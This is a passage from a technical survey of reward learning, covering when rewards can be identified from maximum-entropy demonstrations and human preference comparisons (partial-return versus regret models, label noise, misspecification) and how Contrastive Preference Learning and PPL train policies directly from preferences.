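| L always pays 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0.731 |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.500 |

All four rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour in the original environment. Setting the reward for R to zero gives the right forecast, even though R's true reward at s0 is 1, because the mistake only shifts both rewards there by the same constant. The other two assumptions are wrong about s1, which changes the apparent value of L at s0. A reference payoff therefore identifies the reward only if the analyst has independent grounds for it, such as an action known to have no effect and zero reward.

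### Finite data and estimated dynamics

These theorems assume that the analyst knows the expert's policy exactly. In practice, the analyst estimates it by counting actions, and the formulas use the logarithms of the estimates, which are sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Estimating a log-probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 380 visits to the state for an action that the expert takes half the time, but about 38,000 visits for an action that it takes 1% of the time. An expert with a low temperature rarely makes mistakes, so its demonstrations provide little evidence about how much reward a mistake would lose.

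Shehab and colleagues changed the reward five times during each 50-step episode in a 5 × 5 grid, then tested how much data their algorithm needed to find the changes. Given the exact policy, it found all five. It found an average of 1.1 changes from 200,000 episodes and 3.5 from a million, and it needed eight million to find all five reliably. The algorithm errs by finding too few changes, because noisy estimates are compatible with explanations that have fewer changes.

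Similar environments make the problem worse. If L at s0 in the two-step example still leads to s1 99% of the time, the log-odds of L differ from the original by only 0.01 V*(s1), or about 0.02. The analyst has to divide this difference by 0.01 to recover V*(s1), which also multiplies any estimation error by 100. An error of 0.02 in the log-odds would shift both rewards at s1 by 2. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the linear equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data do not cause large errors in the solution.

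Estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank test misleading. A little noise can turn two identical equations into slightly different ones and raise the rank, so the reward may appear identifiable when it isn't. If the error in each estimated transition matrix is at most ε, Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the test matrix to exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. This singular value measures how far the matrix is from losing a further rank. With four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε. Halving ε takes about four times as many observations.

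*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the estimation error for a finite amount of data, but the error is measured against one member of the equivalence class, chosen by a least-squares criterion. More data bring the estimate closer to that member, which may still differ from the expert's actual reward.

### Demonstrators who plan differently

The most serious objection is that people aren't maximum-entropy planners. Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people avoid risk and discount the future hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and less steeply over long ones. The standard models assume exponential discounting and no risk aversion. Skalse and Abate therefore ask which errors in the assumed model still let the analyst recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly by ordinary return.

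*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for the maximum-entropy model, a wrong temperature is the only error that never changes the ranking of policies. If the analyst assumes that α is 2 when it is really 1, every inferred reward doubles, apart from the usual shaping term, and the ranking stays the same. A wrong temperature is also the only harmless error for the Boltzmann-rational model, which applies the softmax to hard values (those computed without the entropy bonus). Assuming one of these models when the demonstrator follows the other can therefore produce a wrong ranking. For a model in which the demonstrator always acts optimally, no error is harmless.

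An analyst who needs only an optimal policy, not the full ranking, can tolerate more errors in the Boltzmann-rational model. The model yields an optimal policy for any demonstrator who takes every action some of the time and takes the best actions most often. Maximum-entropy agents don't always meet this condition. Suppose action R ends the task with a reward of 1, while action L leads to a choice between two actions that each give a reward of 0.9. R is the better action, but a maximum-entropy agent with α = 1 plays L 64% of the time, because the later choice adds log 2 of entropy. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that L is better.

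Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause much larger errors. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small mistake in either can produce a large error in the reward. In the two-step example, suppose the agent doesn't discount but the analyst assumes that γ = 0.9. The observed policy then fits a reward that pays about −50 for L and −52 for R at s1, and 46 more for L than for R at s0. If an engineer uses this reward without discounting, the maximum-entropy agent plays L at s0 only 2% of the time, instead of 75.5%. An ordinary reward-maximiser chooses R at s0, which is wrong under the true reward.

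Like the theorem on transfer, this result allows rewards of any size. An analyst who also knew that the reward for R at s1 is zero could rule out this reward function. Fixing the reward for R at zero in both states gives a reward of −0.79 for L at s0 instead of −1, and the forecast for the changed environment is 0.313 instead of 0.269. A slightly wrong discount factor therefore does limited harm in this example if the analyst has reliable information about the size of the rewards.

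Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy can lead to a completely wrong reward. The proof relies on rewards close to zero. If the reward for L at s1 is 0.01 higher than the reward for R, the agent chooses L 50.25% of the time, and if it is 0.01 lower, 49.75%. A tiny error in measuring the policy can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such rewards may be unlikely in practice and that excluding them would be natural, so this result is less worrying than the ones about discounting and dynamics.

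One response is to use better models of behaviour. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found in 2021 that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve, according to Skalse and Abate. Rolland and colleagues show that their results still hold if any strongly convex function replaces the entropy term, which allows other kinds of random choice. They leave open whether this flexibility helps to describe real people. The change doesn't address hyperbolic discounting, because their proofs still use a fixed discount factor.

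Learning the model of behaviour from the same demonstrations as the reward creates a further ambiguity. A person who maximises r acts exactly like one who minimises −r, so demonstrations alone cannot show which description is right. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because some of the simplest combinations of a reward and a model of behaviour are badly wrong. Skalse and Abate conclude that engineers should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, evaluate the rewards it produces, and consider combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

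## Can the reward be recovered from preferences?

Demonstrations leave β(s) undetermined because an agent's choices depend only on the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows. A comparison can isolate a single step, so preferences could in principle reveal more. Whether they do depends on what people compare in two segments.

### Two models of a comparison

Both standard models use the logistic formula and differ only in the score. The partial-return model scores a segment σ by

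G(σ) = Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t).

The regret model, which Knox and colleagues introduced, replaces G(σ) with −Reg(σ), where

Reg(σ) = Σ_t γ^t ( V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t) ).

Suppose a person compares L with R at s0 in the two-step example. L gives a reward of 0 and R gives a reward of 1, so under the partial-return model the person prefers L with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.269. The soft regrets are 0.281 for L and 1.408 for R, so under the regret model the probability is 0.755, or 0.731 with the hard values that Knox and colleagues use. The models also give different results when the person compares L at s0 with L at s1. Under partial return, the person prefers L at s1 with probability 0.881, because the reward of 2 arrives there. Under hard regret, the person is indifferent, because both decisions are optimal.

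When transitions are deterministic, the intermediate values cancel, and for a segment of n steps

−Reg(σ) = G(σ) + γ^n V*(s_n) − V*(s_0).

Under the regret model, a segment therefore scores higher for ending in a good state and lower for starting in one. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape that slightly reduces its reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, but the second has lower regret.

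If both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, the two value terms are the same for both segments, so the models give the same preference probability. In the example, both give LL a probability of 0.731 against R. Complete language model responses to the same prompt also meet these conditions.

Because regret doesn't depend on luck, a person who follows the regret model scores a winning lottery ticket the same as a losing one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

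### What regret comparisons identify

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable at the policy level, meaning that unlimited labels determine the set of optimal policies. These labels show which segment of each pair people prefer more than half the time, and this ranks all segments by regret. The minimum possible hard regret is known to be zero, so the top-ranked segments have zero regret and contain only optimal actions. Every optimal action also appears in at least one of these segments, since an agent can take it and then continue optimally. The top-ranked segments therefore contain every optimal action in every state, which determines the set of optimal policies.

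In the example, the two L actions tie for first, followed by R at s0 and then R at s1. The optimal policy is to play L in both states.

The argument requires only that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose equally often between segments with equal regret. They don't have to follow the logistic formula. The argument works even if they never make mistakes, although only the order of the regrets can then be inferred from the labels. If the reward for L at s1 were 3 instead of 2, the regrets of R would become 2 at s0 and 3 at s1, and the order would stay the same. Labels that follow the logistic formula would distinguish the two rewards, because the probability of preferring L to R at s0 would rise from 0.731 to 0.881.

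The proof needs hard regret. Suppose R ends the episode with a reward of 1, and L leads to a choice between two actions that each pay 0.9. With soft values at α = 1, L has the lowest regret (0.44), followed by the two later actions (0.69 each) and R (1.03). If R paid 0.8 instead, the regrets would be 0.37, 0.69 and 1.17, so the ranking would be the same. Noiseless comparisons of single steps by soft regret therefore can't show whether R pays 1 or 0.8, even though an ordinary reward-maximiser would choose R in the first case and L in the second.

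A more practical limitation is that the person must know which actions are optimal. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is weaker when people have less expertise. Someone who wrongly believes that L at s0 ends the episode would prefer R, and the learner would learn to play R even with unlimited labels from that person. A person who judges by partial return only needs to evaluate what the segment contains.

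### Three ways that partial return fails

Knox and colleagues show that the partial-return model fails the same test in three situations.

**Noiseless labels.** An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that pays r_win half the time and −10 otherwise. Someone who always picks the segment with the higher partial return ranks a win above the safe option and the safe option above a loss, for any positive r_win. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if r_win is 11, which makes it the better choice, but −0.5 if r_win is 9, which makes it the worse one. The labels are the same in both cases because they show only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Regret labels differ because both outcomes of the gamble rank above the safe option when r_win is 11 and below it when r_win is 9.

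Noiseless comparisons can also fail to identify the reward in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can end an episode directly from its start state or go to a neighbouring state and end it from there. Ending it directly gives a reward of −3 and every other move gives −1, so the detour is better, with a total of −2. If every other move gave −2, the detour would total −4 and the direct route would be better. In both cases, single-step comparisons show only that ending the episode directly is the worst move and that the others tie. Knox and colleagues describe how to build similar environments for longer segments, by making the detour one step longer than the segments that people see.

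**Tasks of variable length.** Adding a constant c to every reward changes the partial returns of equal-length segments by the same amount, so it cancels in every comparison between them. It can still change which behaviour is best if episodes vary in length. In the two-step example, adding −2 to every reward gives the following:

| | L at s0 | R at s0 | L at s1 | R at s1 | Return of LL | Return of R |
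|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shifted reward | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

The best plan changes from LL to R, and the maximum-entropy agent's probability of playing L at s0 falls from 0.755 to 0.295. Under partial return, the probabilities for all single-step comparisons stay the same, including the 0.269 probability of preferring L to R at s0. Under hard regret, the probability of preferring L to R at s0 falls from 0.731 to 0.269, so the change can be detected from the labels.

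This problem also affects noisy labels, and Knox and colleagues report that it was dramatic in their own experiments. In a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, a learned reward that is too high by 2 gives the agent +1 for every step, and the optimal policy is to avoid the goal forever. They suggest this may partly explain why researchers often give all episodes the same length. Another remedy is to let a finished episode continue with zero reward, so that people can compare episodes of different lengths. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) adds 50 synthetic comparisons to each dataset to compensate for the missing information.

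The discount factor γ doesn't affect the first reward in a segment, so comparisons of one-step segments by partial return are the same whatever γ is. Under hard regret, they can change with γ. In the example, if γ is 0.4 instead of 1, the reward of 2 at s1 is worth only 0.8 at s0, and R becomes the better action. The probability of preferring L to R at s0 under hard regret then falls from 0.731 to 0.450.

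However, single-step regret comparisons don't identify the discount factor γ. If the reward for each action equals its optimal advantage, every state has value zero for any γ, so this reward always fits the labels. The regret model still passes the test because this reward gives the right optimal policies with every γ. Partial-return comparisons identify γ once segments have two steps. The log-odds of preferring LL to LR are 2γ, and the log-odds of preferring L to R at s1 alone are 2, so dividing the first by the second gives γ.

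### What partial return recovers and regret does not

These results favor regret only for finding the optimal policies in one environment. Partial return is better for recovering the reward itself, which is a stricter standard. If the labels follow the logistic formula exactly, the log-odds of any comparison equal the difference between the two scores. Comparing single steps under partial return therefore gives the difference between any two rewards, leaving only one constant unknown. In the example, the rewards must be c, 1 + c, 2 + c and c for some number c.

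Regret comparisons identify the advantages, which leave the function β(s) undetermined. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 dimensions. Partial-return comparisons determine 399 of them, and regret comparisons determine 300. The one dimension that partial-return comparisons leave undetermined can change which plan is best, but the 100 that regret comparisons leave undetermined never affect the optimal policy in the original environment.

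The ranking reverses when the environment changes. If L at s0 ends the episode immediately, the partial-return learner can still use the fact that L's reward there is 1 less than R's, and it correctly predicts that the maximum-entropy agent will play L with probability 0.269. The regret learner can't predict this probability because it depends on β(s1). The constant could still make the partial-return learner's predictions wrong in a new environment where the agent chooses between a short episode and a long one.

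Preferences based on partial return also show how an action's reward depends on its outcome. In the gamble above, payoffs of 11 for a win and −10 for a loss average 0.5, and so do payoffs of 1 and 0. Regret averages over chance, so regret comparisons can't distinguish these pairs. Logistic labels based on partial return do distinguish them, because the gap between a win and the safe option is 11 with the first pair and 1 with the second. If the chance of winning fell to 40%, the gamble would be worth −1.6 with the first pair and 0.4 with the second, so the agent would need to know which pair was correct.

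Neither model is therefore more informative in general. Regret labels would suit someone who wants a policy for the environment in which people made their judgements and can't keep episodes to a fixed length. Someone who wants a reward that also works elsewhere would need labels based on partial return, plus one known reward to fix the constant. But a designer can't just choose between them, because people judge in their own way, and regret predicted people's judgements better in the data that Knox and colleagues collected.

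### Why noise helps

Mistakes in a person's choices help a learner infer the reward because the probability of a mistake depends on the size of the gap between the two segments. Under the logistic model, a person prefers the better segment 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% of the time when it is 2. A perfectly consistent person would choose the better segment every time in both cases, so the learner couldn't tell the two gaps apart. *Human irrationality* (2021) argues similarly that systematic departures from rational behaviour in demonstrations carry extra information about the reward, provided that the learner models them correctly.

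Skalse and colleagues take this furthest. They allow a person to compare a single step with an empty segment, which has a return of zero. Inverting the logistic formula then gives the reward for that step directly:

r = log( P/(1 − P) ), where P is the probability of preferring the step to nothing.

Comparisons with nothing also identify the constant. In the example, a person would prefer R at s0 to nothing with probability 0.731, which gives a reward of 1. It's unclear how to ask a person this question through an interface, since "nothing" has to mean a reward of zero rather than an average or a typical step.

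Noiseless comparisons can reveal the relative sizes of rewards in special cases. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions that give rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice has the same discounted return as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the rewards. Other environments have no such ties, and any rewards with the same order and the same zeros produce the same comparisons. A more reliable method is to ask people to compare lotteries, which are probability distributions over complete episodes. If a person accepts the even gamble when r_win is 11 and declines it when r_win is 9, their choices reveal the difference even if they never make mistakes.

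Estimating the size of a gap from the noise in a person's choices takes many labels. Estimating log-odds of 1 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 2,000 labels of the same pair, and larger gaps take more. In the gamble, a person would choose the safe option over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if r_win is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. Very noisy choices also give little information, because the preference probabilities are then all close to 50%. Suppose a person's log-odds are k times the gap, with k known. Each label then gives k²p(1 − p) of statistical information about the size of the gap, where p is the probability of choosing the better segment. For a given gap, this is greatest when k makes p about 92%.

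Noise also slows learning in practice. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 comparisons in which logistic noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The results still followed the square-root-logarithmic trend seen without noise, but the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theorem predicts the same trend for noisy labels only once there are more comparisons.

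A more serious problem is that the logistic curve may be wrong. Suppose a person follows it except that they answer at random one time in twenty. They then choose the worse segment at least 2.5% of the time, so the log-odds can never exceed 3.66, and a learner that assumes the logistic curve would infer nearly equal gaps when the true gaps are 10 and 20. The data can reveal some such errors, because under the logistic model the log-odds of A over C must equal those of A over B plus those of B over C.

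There is evidence that real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry curve well. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes a dataset in which labellers stated how much they would pay for the better of two responses, and the distribution of these amounts didn't match Bradley–Terry assumptions. Training on the amounts instead of ordinary choices reduced the mean squared error in the inferred reward differences by 56%. Labellers reported that giving the amounts took 6–10% longer per comparison, which is a small increase if the alternative is to infer the sizes of reward differences from how often people err. Knox and colleagues' theorem about regret is less affected by a poor fit, because it uses only which segment people prefer more often.

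### Which pairs people must compare

The definition Knox and colleagues use assumes that people compare every pair of segments, but with logistic labels, far fewer pairs are enough. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) treats identifiability as a property of the comparison graph, which has a node for each item and an edge for each pair that people have compared. If the graph is connected, adding one linear condition, such as requiring the scores to average zero, determines every score. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 single steps and 79,800 possible pairs, but 399 well-chosen pairs connect the graph.

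If the graph has separate pieces, each piece has its own unknown constant. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that this happens when people compare texts only within one domain, such as poems with other poems. The scores then can't be used to compare a poem with a text from another domain.

For sequential tasks, the missing links between states matter much more under partial return than under regret. Suppose people only compare actions in the same state. In the two-step example, the labels under partial return show that R's reward is 1 higher than L's at s0 and that L's is 2 higher than R's at s1, but they don't relate the rewards at s0 to those at s1. Subtracting 2 from both rewards at s1 fits the labels equally well and makes R the best action at s0. This change is not shaping, because the rewards at s0 don't change to offset the lower value of s1.

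Regret comparisons within each state are enough to identify the optimal policy. They determine the advantages in that state up to a constant, which is fixed by the fact that the largest advantage is zero for hard values, or that the exponentiated advantages sum to 1 for soft values (at α = 1). The learner doesn't need comparisons across states because people who judge by regret have already taken later states into account.

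Using longer segments can leave part of the reward unidentified in another way. In a deterministic environment, shaping adds β(s_0) − γ^n β(s_n) to the partial return of an n-step segment. The intermediate terms cancel, so a comparison provides information about β only if the segments start or end in different states. A dataset of complete episodes from the same start state provides no information about β. In the example, such a dataset shows that the returns of LL, LR and R differ by 2 and 1. This leaves two of the four reward dimensions undetermined, the same number as with regret.

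### When the noise level is unknown

The logistic formula with a slope of 1 assumes that a given reward gap always produces the same amount of noise in the labels. If the slope is an unknown positive number k, the labels determine only k times the gap. For example, a gap of 2 with k = 1 and a gap of 1 with k = 2 give the same label probabilities. In that case, partial return identifies one person's reward up to a positive factor and a constant.

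If the true k is 2 and the learner assumes 1, every inferred reward doubles. An ordinary reward-maximiser behaves as before, but a maximum-entropy agent becomes less random unless the designers also raise α.

Labels from several annotators are harder to combine when their noise levels differ. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator an unknown slope, which may be negative for someone who consistently reports the opposite of the intended preference. The paper proves that the labels determine the trajectories' rewards up to an additive constant and a factor if comparisons connect all the trajectories and annotators are connected to one another by pairs that they have both labelled and whose rewards differ. Suppose one annotator compares only A with B, another compares only B with C, and each prefers the first option 73% of the time. The two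 reward gaps are equal if the annotators are equally noisy, but the data don't show whether they are.

The factor may also be negative. Reversing every reward and every annotator's slope leaves the labels unchanged, so we can't tell from the data whether most annotators are reliable or most report the opposite of the truth. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber the others. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one reversed, their algorithm recovered the correct sign in all 200 runs when it started from a reward of zero, but in only 36% when it started from a large random reward. With one reliable annotator and three reversed, starting from zero always produced the wrong sign. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover their tests with simulated robots, because those tests gave each annotator a separate set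 of pairs.

If the slope can vary from pair to pair, much less is identifiable. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds for options i and j as

β_ij(v_i − v_j) + η_ij

in its own notation, where v is the reward, β_ij ≥ 0 measures how much attention the person pays to the reward difference, and η_ij is a default tendency to pick one of the options. A default might be a habit of choosing the longer answer. For any rewards at all, one can choose defaults that reproduce the observed probabilities exactly. If the defaults are zero but attention can still vary, any rewards in the right order fit. Neither more labels nor a larger model helps, because every explanation predicts the same labels. A learner has to find some other evidence about attention and defaults or assume that they follow a simple pattern.

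Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, instead limit how far the labels can depart from a known curve. Each of M sources labels one comparison per episode, and its preference probabilities may differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over K episodes. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm's cumulative regret (in the online-learning sense) is at most √(K/M) + ω. Quadrupling the number of sources halves the first term but leaves the second unchanged. They also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm's regret depends on ω, so collecting more labels with the same bias doesn't remove its effect.

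### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues classify data sources by which changes to the reward leave the data unchanged. The table gives their main results and the two cases derived above for single steps and regret. The logistic comparisons have a known slope. The last two columns show whether the data suffice in the same environment. The table leaves out changes to rewards that the agent can never reach and, for policies and regret, changes that preserve each action's average reward.

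| Data | Changes it cannot detect | Ordinary optimal policy? | Maximum-entropy policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic comparisons of segments by partial return, including an empty one | None | Yes | Yes |
| Logistic comparisons of single steps by partial return | One constant | If a constant shift is harmless | If a constant shift is harmless |
| Logistic comparisons of complete episodes | Shaping with the same β at every start state | Yes | Yes |
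| Noiseless comparisons of segments by partial return | Positive rescaling, and more in some environments | Not always | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of lotteries over complete episodes | Positive rescaling, and shaping with the same β at every start state | Yes | No |
| Logistic comparisons by regret | Any shaping | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum-entropy demonstrations | Any shaping | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary optimal demonstrations that include every optimal action | Any change that preserves the optimal actions | Yes | No |

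Noiseless comparisons of segments can fail to identify an ordinary optimal policy when outcomes are random, as in the gamble, or when people see only segments of a fixed length.

The classification also shows which kinds of data are worth combining. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone whenever each is affected by some change to the reward that doesn't affect the other. Regret comparisons and maximum-entropy demonstrations are affected by the same changes, so adding one to the other doesn't help in the limit of unlimited data. Maximum-entropy demonstrations do complement partial-return comparisons of single steps when episodes vary in length. In the two-step example, the comparisons give rewards of c, 1 + c, 2 + c and c, where c is an unknown constant. A maximum-entropy agent with these rewards would have log-odds of 1.127 + c for L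 over R at s0, because L leads to a second decision and collects the constant twice. The demonstrations show log-odds of 1.127, so c must be zero, and the two sources together determine all four rewards. In a task that never ends, the constant is a shaping term, so neither source can determine it, but it has no effect on the policy.

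## How can a policy be learned from regret-based preferences without a reward model?

The usual way to learn from comparisons is to fit a reward model to people's labels and then run reinforcement learning on that reward. Reinforcement learning is often unstable, because policy gradient estimates are noisy and value functions are trained on their own predictions. If people compare segments by regret, the reward model is also unnecessary, since their labels already contain information about the optimal policy. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the labels.

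### From comparisons to a supervised loss

CPL assumes that people follow the logistic model and score each segment by its discounted sum of soft optimal advantages, Σ_t γ^t A*(s_t,a_t). Earlier algorithms for regret-based preferences had to compute these advantages from a reward estimate that kept changing during training, and researchers had tested them only in simple grid worlds. CPL replaces A*(s,a) with α log π*(a|s) and then puts the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of π*. For a pair in which a person preferred segment σ⁺ to segment σ⁻, the loss is

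−log logistic( α Σ_{σ⁺} γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − α Σ_{σ⁻} γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent, as with any classifier. The learner needs no reward model, value function or new episodes.

In the two-step example with α = 1, suppose people compare L with R at s0. The predicted probability that they prefer L is π_θ(L|s0)/(π_θ(L|s0) + π_θ(R|s0)), which equals π_θ(L|s0) because the two probabilities sum to 1. If they prefer L 75.5% of the time, the loss is smallest when the policy plays L with probability 0.755, as π* does.

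A robot's actions are continuous, so Hejna and colleagues use a policy that outputs a mean action and adds Gaussian noise of fixed width. Apart from constants, the log-probability of an action is then minus its squared distance from the mean. Training therefore moves the policy's mean closer to the actions in preferred segments than to those in rejected ones.

### Why unlimited labels recover the optimal policy

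Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers π* from unlimited labels if people follow this model and the policy class can represent π*. Here Â denotes α log π_θ. The loss is smallest when the predicted preference probability is correct for every pair, so any two segments must differ in score by the same amount under Â as under A*. The proof exponentiates this equality and sums over the last action of one segment. The exponentials of A*/α and Â/α both sum to 1 over actions, so the last step drops out of the equation. Repeating this removes the whole segment and then all but one step of the other, which leaves Â = A*.

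This argument works as written only for γ = 1, the value in CPL's experiments. With γ < 1, the last advantage carries a factor of γ^t, and the exponentials no longer sum to 1. The theorem still holds, by a shorter route. Take two segments that are identical except that one ends with action a and the other with action b. Everything else cancels, so

Â(s,a) − Â(s,b) = A*(s,a) − A*(s,b).

In that state, Â and A* can differ only by a constant, and normalisation makes that constant zero. If a state never comes last in a segment, the same comparison works once the advantages of the steps that follow are known.

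Normalisation also removes the unknown constant that partial-return comparisons leave in a reward model. Adding such a constant, c, to every log-probability would multiply the probabilities by e^c, so they would no longer add up to 1 unless c were zero.

The theorem depends on soft regret. A person who judges by hard regret is indifferent between L at s0 and L at s1, because both are optimal. A policy that fits this person's comparisons within each state plays L with probability 0.731 at s0 and 0.881 at s1, so it predicts that the person will prefer L at s0 to L at s1 45% of the time instead of 50%. No policy can therefore fit all of this person's labels exactly. The mismatch grows when one state has many optimal actions, because each has zero hard regret but the policy gives each a low probability.

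Hejna and colleagues also point out that CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward, no matter how few labels it has. This guarantee is weak, because the policy is already optimal for some reward before training.

### Why limited labels leave many solutions

With a finite dataset, CPL is a form of logistic regression. The log-probabilities of all state–action pairs form a vector, log π. Each comparison is a row with entries γ^t for a pair at step t of the preferred segment, −γ^t for a pair at step t of the rejected segment, and 0 elsewhere. These rows form the comparison matrix X. The loss depends on the policy only through X log π, so changing log π by a vector that X maps to zero (a vector in the null space of X) doesn't change the loss.

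Normalisation rules out some of these changes, but others remain possible because the probabilities of actions missing from the data can adjust to keep the total at one. Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, in which people compare only the first two and prefer each half the time. Policies with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both minimise the loss, although the second mostly takes an action that nobody has judged. If people always prefer the first action, the loss keeps falling as the ratio of the first probability to the second grows, so the labels don't determine a finite advantage.

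The shortage of comparisons is severe in practice. One of the robot datasets has 10,000 comparisons of segments that contain up to 1.28 million state–action pairs in total. The neural network has to generalise from these comparisons, and nothing in the loss favours actions that appear in the data.

Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1:

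−log logistic( α Σ_{σ⁺} γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) − λα Σ_{σ⁻} γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ).

Raising the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount now lowers the loss, so training favours policies that make the recorded actions likely. Without the bias, both policies in the three-action example have a loss of 0.693 per comparison. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss is 0.88 for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and 1.43 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

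The bias matters even more for a Gaussian policy. Suppose that, in the same state, people always prefer an action of 0.3 to an action of 0.1. Without the bias, increasing the policy's mean always lowers the loss, so the mean grows without limit. With the bias, at λ = 0.5, the best mean is 0.5, which is finite but still above the preferred action.

However, the recovery theorem no longer applies. In the two-step example, with λ = 0.5, α = 1 and unlimited labels comparing L with R at s1, the policy learns to play L with probability 0.93 instead of 0.881. This may be acceptable if the policy only needs to choose good actions, but its log-probabilities are no longer correct advantages.

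### CPL's robot experiments

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and moves objects. They trained mediocre policies, with success rates from 16% on Button Press to 60% on Drawer Open, and cut recordings of the policies' behaviour into 64-step segments. The "dense" dataset had 2,500 segments and labels for every pair, while the "sparse" one had 20,000 segments and used each in only one comparison. A program labelled the pairs by estimating regret with the value function of a near-perfect policy.

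CPL first imitated the recorded behaviour and then trained on the comparisons. With dense data, its success rate was 80.0% on Bin Picking, 83.6% on Drawer Open and 24.5% on Button Press. With sparse data, it outperformed the earlier offline methods on five of the six tasks when the policy observed the state directly. When the policy used camera images, CPL and P-IQL, the main reward-based method, performed about equally well on sparse data, but CPL was 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

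P-IQL learns a reward from the comparisons and then applies implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that trains on recorded data. It assumes that preferences follow partial return, but a reward model fitted to regret labels approximates A*, which leads to the same maximum-entropy policy as the true reward. Evaluating another method against P-IQL therefore compares two ways of training a policy, not how well the two preference models describe human judgements.

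Hejna and colleagues tried several methods of estimating regret that are equivalent in theory but found that they gave different results in practice. They chose the method whose estimates agreed best with the others. It adds up a segment's rewards and corrects for the values of its first and last states.

### The objection that CPL assumes optimal behaviour

Cho and colleagues argue that CPL's interpretation of data from imperfect policies is wrong, because the optimal advantage does not depend on which policy produced the data. They call the resulting error "likelihood mismatch".

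Their example has two states, X and Y, and two policies. Y looks better under a poor policy, where it scores 10, but X looks better under the optimal policy, where it scores 20. A learner can reconcile these results if it is told which policy produced each trajectory. If it instead assumes that the optimal policy produced all the data, it attributes the contradictory outcomes to randomness in the environment and may rank Y above X.

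In the two-step example, suppose an agent always plays R at s1, and people judge its choices at s0 by behaviour-policy regret, which is 2.408 for L and 1.408 for R. The agent's mistake at s1 makes L look worse than R, although L is the better first action. People therefore prefer L only 26.9% of the time, and CPL learns to play L with probability 0.269 instead of 0.755.

The contradiction in the illustration arises only if people take the agent's later mistake into account. It doesn't arise if they judge by optimal-advantage regret, because their labels then don't depend on the policy that produced a segment. CPL still accounts for mistakes inside a segment, because it scores every action the person sees.

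It is also unclear how people could judge by behaviour-policy regret. Two policies can produce identical segments and then behave differently, so the segments have different behaviour-policy regrets, but someone who sees only the segments can't tell them apart. Optimal-advantage regret avoids this problem but requires people to know what optimal behaviour would achieve. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which people need to understand only how the environment responds to the policy they are evaluating. The paper argues that this may be much less than the regret model requires.

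### Adding the behaviour policy to the loss

Cho and colleagues' algorithm, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), stores the policy that produced each segment along with the preference label. Let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the policies behind the preferred and rejected segments. The Policy Deviation Theorem turns behaviour-policy regret into a log-probability and a sequential KL divergence, so the difference in score between the segments becomes

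α Σ_t [ log π_θ(a_t⁺|s_t⁺) − log π_θ(a_t⁻|s_t⁻) − D(μ⁺ ‖ π_θ; s_t⁺,a_t⁺) + D(μ⁻ ‖ π_θ; s_t⁻,a_t⁻) ].

The first two terms come from CPL. Cho and colleagues call the other two "contrastive KL regularisation" because they pull the learned policy towards the policy that produced the preferred segment and push it away from the one that produced the rejected segment.

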